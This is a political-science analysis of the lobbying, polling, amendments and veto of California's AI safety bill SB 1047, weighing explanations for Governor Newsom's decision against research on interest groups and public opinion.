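Suppose a bill would cost each of five AI labs $10 million, and one lab could cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 20 percentage points with a $1 million campaign. The lab can expect to save $2 million, so the campaign is worthwhile even if the other four do nothing. Suppose the bill's protection is also worth $10 to each of 39 million Californians. A phone call that raises the bill's chances by one in a million is then worth a thousandth of a cent to the caller. Although the public has $390 million at stake in this invented case and the labs have $50 million, only a lab has a financial reason to act on its own.

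The labs in the example are a concentrated interest, a small group whose members each have a large stake. Olson thought large groups could also organize if they offered members something outsiders could not get, such as insurance or help bargaining with an employer. People join for these benefits, and lobbying is a by-product. Chambers of commerce and trade unions both work this way.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

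| | Many people benefit | A few people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | majoritarian politics, such as Social Security | client politics, such as a subsidy for one industry |
| **A few people pay** | entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety rules | interest-group politics, such as a dispute between employers and unions |

SB 1047 fits best with the car safety rules, because a few developers would have paid for precautions that protected everyone. Wilson thought such laws were hard to pass and usually needed a political entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of an unorganized public. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s, and Wiener tried to do it for AI.

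The bill fits the scheme badly in other ways. Nader could point to people who had died in crashes, while Wiener was trying to prevent disasters that had not happened. Part of the bill, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, would also have benefited a smaller group, university researchers and startups. According to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, the cluster was the idea of the co-sponsor Economic Security Project Action, whose wish list was combined with the safety groups' in a single bill.

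Wilson's scheme also depends on who people think will pay. Opponents spent much of their campaign arguing that startups, open-source developers and California workers would bear the bill's costs, along with a few rich labs. Voters and legislators who believed this would no longer have seen the bill as a cheap way to protect the public.

### What the opponents objected to

Meta complained mainly about technical standards and open-source models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June letter in which Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Meta also argued that developers would stop publishing their models if they could be held responsible for everything other people did with them.

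Meta had a stake in this argument because users had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times. The shutdown requirement would not have applied to those copies. But developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights, so they would have had to consider before release how other people might modify it. That is harder than controlling a model on the company's own servers, and Meta was right that the bill would have burdened open releases more.

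Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to a state making the rules. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He accepted state laws on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. No amendment could have met this objection, and Congress was not close to passing a comparable law.

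Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, gave the longest list of objections. It wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would burden startups, create criminal liability, favor closed models over open ones and violate the US Constitution by interfering with trade between states. It added that existing law prohibited biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

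The firm's argument about startups was partly wrong. The fine-tuning rule applied only to a company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The firm argued that the rule would soon catch many companies because at least three existing models exceeded that threshold, but those models had used that much computing power over their entire training. Its complaint that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning was better founded.

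Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organized a letter that more than 130 founders signed. They warned that a developer could be jailed merely because others misused its software in ways it had not foreseen. This was false. The July text required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires deliberate lying, so an honest mistake would not have sent anyone to prison.

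Trade associations repeated many of these points. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, warned of damage to the state's economy. SIIA (2024), a software association, gave the same warning in a joint letter with the Consumer Technology Association. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

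Chamber of Progress told legislators in June that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies. Two of those companies, Google and Meta, were corporate members of the group, and both opposed the bill. The group says its members have no vote on its positions. But Google and Meta would have had little reason to fight SB 1047 if they had expected it to protect them from competition.

### Letters, lobbyists and access to the governor

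Letters are the best-documented part of the campaign because the senders published them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed 19 registered opponents in June. Most were business associations, including groups for land title companies and for firms that supply traffic barricades. No AI lab or venture capital firm was on the list. Olson's by-product idea explains well why such associations were there, since a barricade company would never have formed a lobby against AI regulation but already belonged to an association that could register its opposition with almost no effort.

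Startups needed similar help because few of them can afford lobbyists. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the founders' letter "grassroots" and said they had produced it in less than 48 hours, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Bloomberg (2024) later said Lowe's job included orchestrating a pressure campaign around the bill. Both accounts can be true, because many founders disliked the bill and Y Combinator paid a professional to turn their dislike into a campaign.

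Spending is harder to trace because California makes companies report their total lobbying spending and which bills they lobby on, but the published totals do not divide the money between bills. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) put Google's and Meta's combined lobbying from January through June at nearly $800,000, covering SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. CalMatters (2024) found that Google averaged about $261,000 a quarter in that period, which leaves roughly $275,000 for Meta over the six months.

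From July through September, Google's total jumped to $10.7 million. That figure could easily mislead anyone looking for the price of defeating SB 1047. Most of the money went to two groups that ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news. The Computer and Communications Industry Association received $7 million, and the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million. After subtracting those payments,

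$10.7 million − $7 million − $2.75 million = $0.95 million

remains for everything else. Google reported lobbying on more than 30 bills that quarter. Even the remaining $950,000 was more than three times its usual quarterly spending, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of it concerned SB 1047. Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the same quarter, also on all subjects.

Wiener played down Google's lobbying in Sacramento, telling CalMatters that "it was not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company's opposition was "much more online and on social media". His remark carries some weight because he had lost to Google and had reason to blame its money. Neither news outlet reported lobbying totals for OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator or the bill's supporters, so the two sides' spending can't be compared.

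Several members of Congress from the governor's own party opposed the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said she rarely contacted the state legislature and had not expected the bill to move so quickly. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom. They argued that developers could not control what users did with their products and that it was "difficult if impossible to certify certain outcomes", according to Roll Call (2024). Lofgren also wrote to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, and contacted other legislators before a key vote.

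Opponents then cited one another. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li had attacked the bill in a Fortune article, and both the congressional letter and Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill relied on her. OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi in turn. Because several critics were drawing on the same article, the bill seemed by late August to have more separate expert critics than it did. Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* that Li had not disclosed in her article that Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her AI company.

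Public records and Newsom's own words partly show that some opponents could also reach him personally. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including the investor Ron Conway, had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. At Benioff's conference in mid-September, Newsom watched two AI experts argue backstage over whether he should sign the bill. He said that with such a bill, the decision depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are.

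Other claims about access come from journalists and critics. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reported that opponents had hired leading lobbying firms, some of them run by people with ties to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist it called a Newsom confidant. Anonymous supporters of the bill said that Conway had "apparently" lobbied against it. Conway opposed the bill publicly, but there is no published record of what he or Kinney said to the governor.

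### How concentrated were the interests?

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but the loudest opponents were Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which did not train frontier models. Olson's theory predicts instead that the companies facing the largest direct costs will lead the fight. The two investors had an indirect stake, because many companies they had invested in relied on free models from Meta and others, and legislators who had regulated the largest developers might later regulate smaller ones.

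Some opponents had little or no money at stake. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with the open research group EleutherAI and the company Hugging Face. They supported the goal of responsible development but asked for changes to protect open-source developers (Mozilla, 2024). Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, said the bill overlooked the universities, charities and groups of researchers that also train models (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

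Academic critics often had business ties as well. Li ran a startup that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones if the bill passed, had co-founded the AI company Databricks. These ties make it difficult to count the professors as independent of the industry, though they don't make their arguments wrong. People who believe in open research may well choose to found companies based on it.

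The Democrats in Congress also had their own reasons for opposing the bill. Lofgren's committee was responsible for AI in the House, and she had helped write one of the first federal AI laws, so she had an institutional reason to want Washington in charge. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* said that many people saw Pelosi's statement as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who was expected to compete with Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Critics also pointed out that Google was a major donor to Lofgren and two other signers. These explanations are compatible, and it is impossible to tell from the letters which mattered most.

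Supporters of SB 1047 were organized as well. In June, the committee listed 39 supporters, twice the number of registered opponents. The supporters included the state council of the Service Employees International Union and many small AI safety groups. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined later, partly because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their work. Elon Musk backed the bill, although xAI would have had to comply with it and he had called Wiener an "utter scumbag".

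Wealthy donors helped the safety groups overcome the problem Olson described. Few Californians would have paid a lobbyist to guard against a small risk of disaster, so donors paid for much of the work on the public's behalf. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation, funded the Center for AI Safety, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded other organizations that supported the bill. Opponents used this funding to portray the bill as the project of a small movement.

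"Concentrated interest" therefore fairly describes the frontier labs and the venture capital firms, but not everyone who opposed SB 1047. The fight was mostly between two organized minorities, each claiming to speak for a public that hardly took part. The opponents' advantage was their older and closer relationships with the governor, which matter more when seeking a veto than when seeking legislators' votes.

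### The amendments of 15 August

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company wanted him to remove the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to hold developers liable only after a catastrophe instead of punishing them beforehand for poor precautions. AIPI tested these proposals in its poll of 4 and 5 August.

| Question in AIPI's poll | Stricter option | Looser option | What changed on 15 August |
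|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove the Frontier Model Division | 56% | 16% | removed, with its main duties moved to an existing agency |
| Enforce standards before harm or only after a catastrophe | 69% | 17% | fines only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Let companies redact their published safety protocols | 51% against | 25% for | redactions allowed |
| Broad or narrow whistleblower protection | 69% | 17% | mostly kept, with lighter duties for contractors |
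| Leave the bill as it is or make it less strict | 55% | 23% | less strict overall |

On the first two questions, Wiener moved away from what voters preferred and toward what Anthropic wanted, though he did not accept all of it. The Attorney General could still have gone to court before a disaster, and an imminent threat was enough for a fine. The redaction result also looks worse for the public than it was, because the earlier text had developers send their full protocols to the Division, while the amended bill made them publish a redacted version.

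The poll is weaker evidence on these details than on support for the bill as a whole. Few voters can have had a view on the Frontier Model Division before AIPI described it, and 28 percent still took neither side. AIPI also opposed the amendments and presented some of them as Anthropic's demands. But a 52-point lead for enforcing standards before harm occurs is too large to dismiss for these reasons, and other polls also found that voters generally wanted precautions.

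Voters' answers do not seem to have affected Wiener's decision about the Division. He had said at a Y Combinator event in July that he was open to removing it, weeks before AIPI asked voters about it. He still had to get the bill past the Assembly and the governor, and the Division was easy to give up because it had little organized support.

The bill's supporters described the amendments as ordinary improvements. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, listed 19 changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. By a rough count, 11 of them reduced developers' duties or legal exposure, 4 made the bill stricter and 4 did neither. The reductions included:

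- an end to the perjury penalty
- a $10 million minimum cost before fine-tuning created any duties
- "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" as the legal standard
- no requirement for developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices
- a duty to specify safety tests before release instead of before training

The stricter changes included binding rules for auditors and penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found.

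Several of the reductions fixed real faults. Developers often can't know which tests a model will need before they have trained it, and the fine-tuning threshold addressed the strongest part of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about startups. Even the new legal standard, reasonable care, had an advantage, because courts have long experience with it. Brookings judged the likely result to be "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

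The bill had also become stricter earlier, in June, when the Assembly privacy committee made outside audits mandatory and removed an exemption for models that developers certified as safe. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the exemption was impossible to use because developers had to claim it before training the model. The committee agreed that the exemption made little sense and responded by applying the bill's duties to every covered model.

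The limit on fines is much harder to explain as "ordinary improvement." Under the new rule, a lab that skipped required precautions would not have been fined unless something had gone wrong or was about to. But a fine for skipping them is most useful before a disaster, when there is still time to prevent it. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the bill had been "watered down" and that its remaining value was mainly symbolic. He was right that the bill had been weakened, but he overstated how much, because the final version still contained audits, whistleblower protection and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

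The August concessions won over Anthropic, the company that gained most visibly from them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in June that regulation of this kind was premature, but after the amendments Anthropic concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*. Anthropic did not join the companies that went on to seek a veto.

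Most other opponents still opposed the bill after the amendments. OpenAI sent its letter six days after them. On 28 August, eight organizations including Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council and NetChoice asked Newsom for a veto. They acknowledged that supporters had made the amendments in good faith but objected that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse" (NetChoice, 2024). Wiener could not have satisfied them without abandoning the bill's central idea. The legislature passed the bill within days, and opponents turned to the governor.

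## Does the veto show that industry outweighed the public?

On the day of the veto, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of SB 1047's sponsors, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Her statement appears in Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. She also saw a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action" on AI. Her conclusion, applied to AI policy as a whole, needs four premises:

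1. Most California voters wanted SB 1047 to become law.
2. Newsom had reason to know this.
3. He would have signed the bill if the industry had not opposed it.
4. The case is typical of how governments make policy on frontier AI.

### Did voters want the bill, and did Newsom know?

The best polls put support for SB 1047 at 55 to 65 percent of likely voters, which is enough to say that most voters favored the bill. Saying they wanted it is a stronger claim, because many had probably never heard of it before the interview. But even if few voters were asking for the bill, the governor went against majority opinion by vetoing it.

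Newsom had many chances to see the polls. Politico's California newsletter reported an AIPI result in August, and the sponsors publicized YouGov's national figures eleven days before the veto. The Chamber of Commerce's much less favorable poll was also circulating, but a governor's political staff know how to discount a one-sided question. In public, Newsom spoke of division and did not mention majority support for the bill. "It's divided so many folks," he said in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That describes the experts, donors and politicians who had contacted him better than it describes voters.

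Dean Ball, the critic of the bill who had worked with AIPI, thought Newsom had probably timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers football game for "maximal public inattention". Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill who quoted the remark on his blog thezvi, inferred that Newsom knew the bill was popular and wanted few people to notice. The timing is weak evidence, because his deadline to act was the next day and he was working through nearly a thousand bills. Still, someone had very likely told him about the polls.

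### What Newsom objected to

Newsom (2024) opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then asked whether the state should regulate models based on the cost and computing power needed to develop them or on their actual risks. SB 1047 used cost and computing power, which he thought made it both too narrow and too broad.

Newsom argued that SB 1047 was too narrow because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law that covered only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also argued that it was too broad because it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

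Newsom also asked for better evidence. He wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that the state had to base it on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He agreed with Wiener that some law was needed, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors must face severe and enforceable consequences.

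Wiener replied that Newsom was complaining "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both complaints are true of any rule that uses size as a stand-in for danger. A law that required brake inspections only for heavy trucks, for example, would miss some dangerous cars and burden some safe trucks. Lawmakers have to decide how many such mistakes they can accept, and SB 1047's supporters accepted some partly because a high cost threshold kept startups out of the law.

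Newsom's point about small models is stronger than the replies acknowledged. No state agency could have lowered the bill's cost threshold, so if a newly trained $20 million model had turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover it.

But a gap in coverage is normally a reason to widen a law or add a second one. The veto left both large and small models without the bill's safeguards. The gap would justify having no law only if the bill made people so complacent about small models that the public ended up less safe, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would. Mowshowitz asked whether a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign, and answered "Of course not". The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, doubted that even one person in California believed the gap was the real reason for the veto.

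Newsom preferred to regulate how AI is used, but Mowshowitz argued that people can quickly turn a capable model to almost any purpose after its release, so the developer has to deal with the danger beforehand. This argument is most convincing when a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can then supervise every user. It is less convincing for harms such as biased hiring, which depend heavily on how an employer uses the tool. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes, so its supporters had the stronger argument here.

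Lawmakers can also combine the two approaches. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act sorts most systems by use into categories ranging from minimal risk to prohibited. The Act adds a category for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's computing threshold. A similar law in California would have answered both of Newsom's complaints about size, but it would have regulated far more companies.

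Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped write it. But experts can also base a bill on guesses, so their involvement does not fully answer Newsom's objection. A better reply is that the tests, audits and incident reports that SB 1047 required would have produced much of the evidence Newsom wanted.

Newsom turned to academics for that evidence. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) named Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead the work. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and Mowshowitz took her selection as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in her company, had influenced the governor. But she was also one of the best-known AI researchers in the state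 and had worked with Newsom's administration before, which could explain the choice as well.

Wiener's most practical complaint was that the governor's office had not raised these points while he could still amend the bill. Wiener had rewritten much of it in August to satisfy companies. Governors often stay out of pending legislation, but the Los Angeles Times reported that Newsom offered amendments to a bill on driverless trucks that same year and vetoed it after its backers did not accept them.

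### Did the message repeat the industry's case?

In a letter of 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies gave Newsom a long list of reasons to veto the bill. They criticised it for "demanding unrealistic guarantees" and for imposing liability "regardless of culpability". They also objected to its shutdown rules and to the customer checks it would have required of computing companies.

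| Objection | Opponents who made it | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|---|
| The state should regulate uses and misuse, not models | California Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice | agreed, and made this a central objection |
| The federal government should handle these risks | OpenAI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | disagreed |
| The liability and shutdown rules are unworkable | California Chamber of Commerce | did not mention it |
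| The bill would hurt startups and open-source developers | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | mentioned only harm to innovation in general |

Newsom therefore gave the industry the decision it wanted without adopting most of its reasoning. His complaint that the bill ignored small models even pointed toward regulating more companies. The text of the message fits two explanations. He may have thought about the bill for himself, or he may have wanted to please the industry without openly opposing regulation, which the public favored.

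### What he said and signed before the veto

Newsom explained his thinking more plainly on 17 September, at Salesforce's conference. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he worried SB 1047 would discourage AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He warned that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a "profound impact" on the state's competitiveness. He also said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. But the Los Angeles Times reported that he spoke, too, of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

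That day the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Until then, traders had evidently thought Newsom might either sign or veto the bill. They could not know what he intended, and Ball thought they had been foolish not to expect the veto.

On 17 September, Newsom worried that the bill would regulate too much, and twelve days later he added that it regulated too little. He may have changed his emphasis after studying the bill, but he raised the fear of losing companies first. He did call some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical" than SB 1047, which fits his later preference for rules about particular uses.

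The governor's office said he signed 17 AI bills that month, but its own list contains 18, the same number given in National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024). Most dealt with one use or one kind of harm, such as sexually explicit deepfakes, altered political advertisements, digital copies of performers and health insurers' decisions about treatment. One, SB 896, required the state's emergency services office to assess threats from AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties.

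These laws mostly support Newsom's account of his views, except AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, with only a few exemptions based on the system's purpose. Newsom was evidently willing to put duties directly on developers if the duties were light.

Newsom sometimes defied technology companies. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for minors, over the opposition of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. In 2022 he signed a children's privacy law that NetChoice later sued to block. Both laws protected children, which made them easier to explain to voters than SB 1047. On driverless trucks, he sided with the industry against the Teamsters union two years in a row.

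### Five explanations for the veto

| Explanation | What we would expect if it is right | Evidence that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Industry pressure | a signature if the companies had stayed silent | records of a change of mind after meetings with lobbyists or donors |
| Disagreement over the bill's design | the same objections in private before the lobbying began | staff memos from the spring of 2024, or his decision on a similar bill that companies accepted |
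| Advice from allies in his party | a change of mind after Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress spoke out | records of what they told him, or his decision on a bill that companies opposed and these allies supported |
| Concern for the state's economy | doubts about any bill that might drive investment away, whoever asked | his decision on a costly bill that nobody lobbied against |
| National ambitions | choices that suited donors and voters in other states | campaign memos or polling on AI |

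Concern for the economy has the best direct evidence, because Newsom expressed it himself. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) had already noted in August, before the September veto, that he did not want to overregulate the state's AI industry. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, who denied that Newsom was too close to technology companies, told the Los Angeles Times that a healthy industry was "critical to paying for California's social safety net". Even a governor with no interest in pleasing donors would have had to think about tax revenue.

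Mowshowitz used share prices to test whether the bill really threatened the industry. If it did, he argued, AI companies' shares should have risen when a veto became more likely, but he saw no substantial movement on 17 September or on the Monday after the veto. This test can detect only large effects. Suppose SB 1047 would have cut Nvidia's value by 2 percent. When the bill's chances fell by 26 percentage points, Nvidia's share price should have risen by

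0.26 × 2 percent ≈ 0.5 percent

Nvidia's shares often move by several times that amount in a day for unrelated reasons. The flat prices make it unlikely that investors expected a disaster for large companies, but they are little evidence about startups, whose shares are not publicly traded. They also reflect investors' beliefs, which Newsom may not have shared.

Concern for the economy is difficult to separate from industry pressure. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials look after business even when nobody lobbies them, because jobs and growth depend on what companies decide to do. By that account, the AI companies had influence over Newsom even before they contacted him. But he had to learn from someone that SB 1047 endangered investment, and companies, investors and trade associations warned him most insistently. He would have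 had much less reason to worry without their warnings.

Advice from allies may have made the veto easier for Newsom. Pelosi was among the most powerful Democrats in the country, and her opposition to the bill made a veto easier to defend within his party. But she does not seem to have shaped his reasoning. After the veto she thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", although he had just complained that the bill left smaller models out. Most Democrats in the legislature had voted for the bill, so Newsom would have disappointed some of his party whether he signed or vetoed it.

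National ambitions could explain either decision. A future presidential candidate might veto the bill to keep technology donors or sign it because voters across the country seemed to like it. Dayen (2023), an article about an earlier round of Newsom's vetoes, includes the same speculation but also a reason for caution. Newsom had vetoed 14 percent of bills in 2022, and California's governors had vetoed at least 10 percent in every year since 2004 except 2021, so his veto rate alone doesn't suggest that he was running for president.

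Ball believed at least part of Newsom's own explanation for the veto, and Mowshowitz wrote that he had found nobody else who did. The bills about particular uses suggest that Newsom really did prefer such rules. But his objection to the size threshold seems not to have been decisive, because on 29 September 2025 he signed another AI safety law (Konnath, 2025, *Newsom Signs AI Law Requiring Guardrails, More Disclosures*) that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

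### Would he have signed if the industry had stayed silent?

Newsom signs most of the bills sent to him. In 2024 he vetoed 189 of 1,206, or 15.7 percent, by CalMatters' count. The lower figure of 183 vetoes covers only bills he acted on after the session ended in August. Without industry opposition, SB 1047 would have been a Democratic bill with union support and good polls. A typical bill had about an 84 percent chance of being signed. Newsom's doubts about the design of SB 1047 would have lowered its chance, though probably not below half.

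Newsom also vetoed bills that almost nobody in the legislature opposed, so the base rate should be treated with some caution. The day before he rejected SB 1047, he vetoed another of Wiener's bills, on the companies that negotiate drug prices for health insurers, which had passed 70–0 in the Assembly and 38–2 in the Senate. Newsom doubted that it would work and wanted more data first, much as he wanted more evidence about frontier models. Asking for more evidence may be his habit, or it may be a convenient way to refuse a bill.

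Newsom would more likely than not have signed SB 1047 without the industry's opposition, but public documents can't prove it. Even if he would have, industry didn't quite "outweigh" the public, because voters who rarely thought about AI put little pressure on him. The companies mostly had to overcome the bill's organized supporters.

### Why one person's decision was enough

To override a veto, each house must pass the bill again with "two-thirds of the membership concurring" (California constitution, quoted in Micheli 2025), so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The votes SB 1047 received in August would have been enough in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly.

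In the California State Assembly's roll call, 46 Democrats and two Republicans voted for the bill. Seven Democrats voted against it and nine did not vote, two of them because they were ill. An override would have needed every original supporter to vote against the governor, plus six more votes from those 16 Democrats or from other Republicans. Neither house attempted one, and the bill's history on FastDemocracy ends with "Consideration of Governor's veto pending".

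SB 1047 would probably still have failed if more legislators had voted for it in August. CalMatters found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both houses with more than two-thirds support, and the legislature overrode none of the vetoes. SB 1047 was one of the other 19, so it had weaker support among legislators than about nine in ten of the bills he vetoed.

California legislators last overrode a governor during Jerry Brown's second term, when they did so four times in eight months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once California's governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision* (2018). Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, dates the last override of a whole bill to July 1979 and the last of any kind, on a single spending item, to February 1980. Dayen counted more than 8,700 vetoes between then and October 2023, with no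 overrides. For much of that time, Democrats would have needed Republican votes to override a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021). They have held two-thirds of both houses for most of the period since 2012 but have not overridden a veto.

Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, told CalMatters that "unhappy governors tend to issue more vetoes", especially against members who crossed them. The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested that legislators are sometimes happy to let the governor kill a bill so that they do not have to vote against it. If that happened with SB 1047, some legislators voted for the bill to please its supporters while expecting a veto to stop it from becoming law.

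Legislatures in other states override governors, particularly when the governor belongs to the minority party. MultiState reports that Republicans in Kansas overrode about two-thirds of their Democratic governor's vetoes in the latest session, and that Republicans in Kentucky, who need only a bare majority, overrode nearly all of theirs. California's Democrats have enough seats to override a veto, but the governor is also a Democrat.

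This arrangement favors whoever opposes a new law. SB 1047's supporters had to win the Assembly, the Senate and the governor, while its opponents had to win only one of them. Suppose a popular bill has an 80 percent chance at each stage, and the stages are independent. Its chance of becoming law is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Almost half of such bills would fail even though every decision-maker leaned toward the public's view. Part of the industry's apparent strength was the advantage of defending the status quo, which unions and environmental groups also have when they want to stop a bill.

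### What wider research finds

The best-known evidence that business outweighs the public is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 national poll questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the federal government adopted each change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of middle-income and high-income people separately and measured which side powerful interest groups were on.

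Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when looked at separately. They then put all three into one statistical model, which estimates how much each matters when the other two stay the same. With each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for average citizens, which chance could easily explain. Business groups had more influence than mass-membership groups. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

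Critics question Gilens and Page's conclusion about average citizens. People with middle and high incomes usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose wishes the government followed. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the model explained little of the variation in policy and could miss real influence by ordinary citizens. Gilens and Page's answer to part of this criticism was that ordinary people who get their way only when the affluent agree with them do so by luck rather than through any power of their own.

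The finding about interest groups is the most relevant to SB 1047, and it is less disputed. But organized groups were on both sides of this bill, and Gilens and Page studied federal policy. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) is a closer comparison. In it, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in every state on 39 policies, on subjects such as abortion, education and health care, and found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

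Lax and Phillips also found that states responded strongly to opinion, and the two results are compatible. If a rise in support from 40 to 60 percent raised a policy's chance of adoption from 20 to 45 percent, opinion would make a large difference, but the popular policy would still fail more often than not. Similarly, Newsom's veto of a popular bill does not rule out that public opinion constrained him on other occasions, or that he would have signed SB 1047 if support had reached 85 percent.

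State policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues and in states with professional legislatures and term limits. California has a full-time legislature and term limits, which should have helped the majority, but AI was not very salient. Policy and opinion often differ in American states, so a mismatch needs no special explanation.

### How much can one case show?

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that business usually gets its way over the public and that it does not. If business usually wins, a popular bill that the industry opposes might fail 70 percent of the time. If it does not, the bill might still fail 50 percent of the time, in line with Lax and Phillips. After seeing one such bill fail, the probability that business usually wins should rise from 50 percent to

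0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 58 percent

The numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, a single veto would change the estimate only slightly, because popular bills often fail under both theories.

The single case of SB 1047 is enough to show that majority support in the polls and in both houses does not guarantee that a bill becomes law in California. It could also show how influence works if researchers could follow the decision step by step, a method political scientists call process tracing. A memo showing that Newsom planned to sign until a donor called would be more useful than several more polls, as would notes showing that his staff already objected to the size threshold in the spring. Neither kind of document is public.

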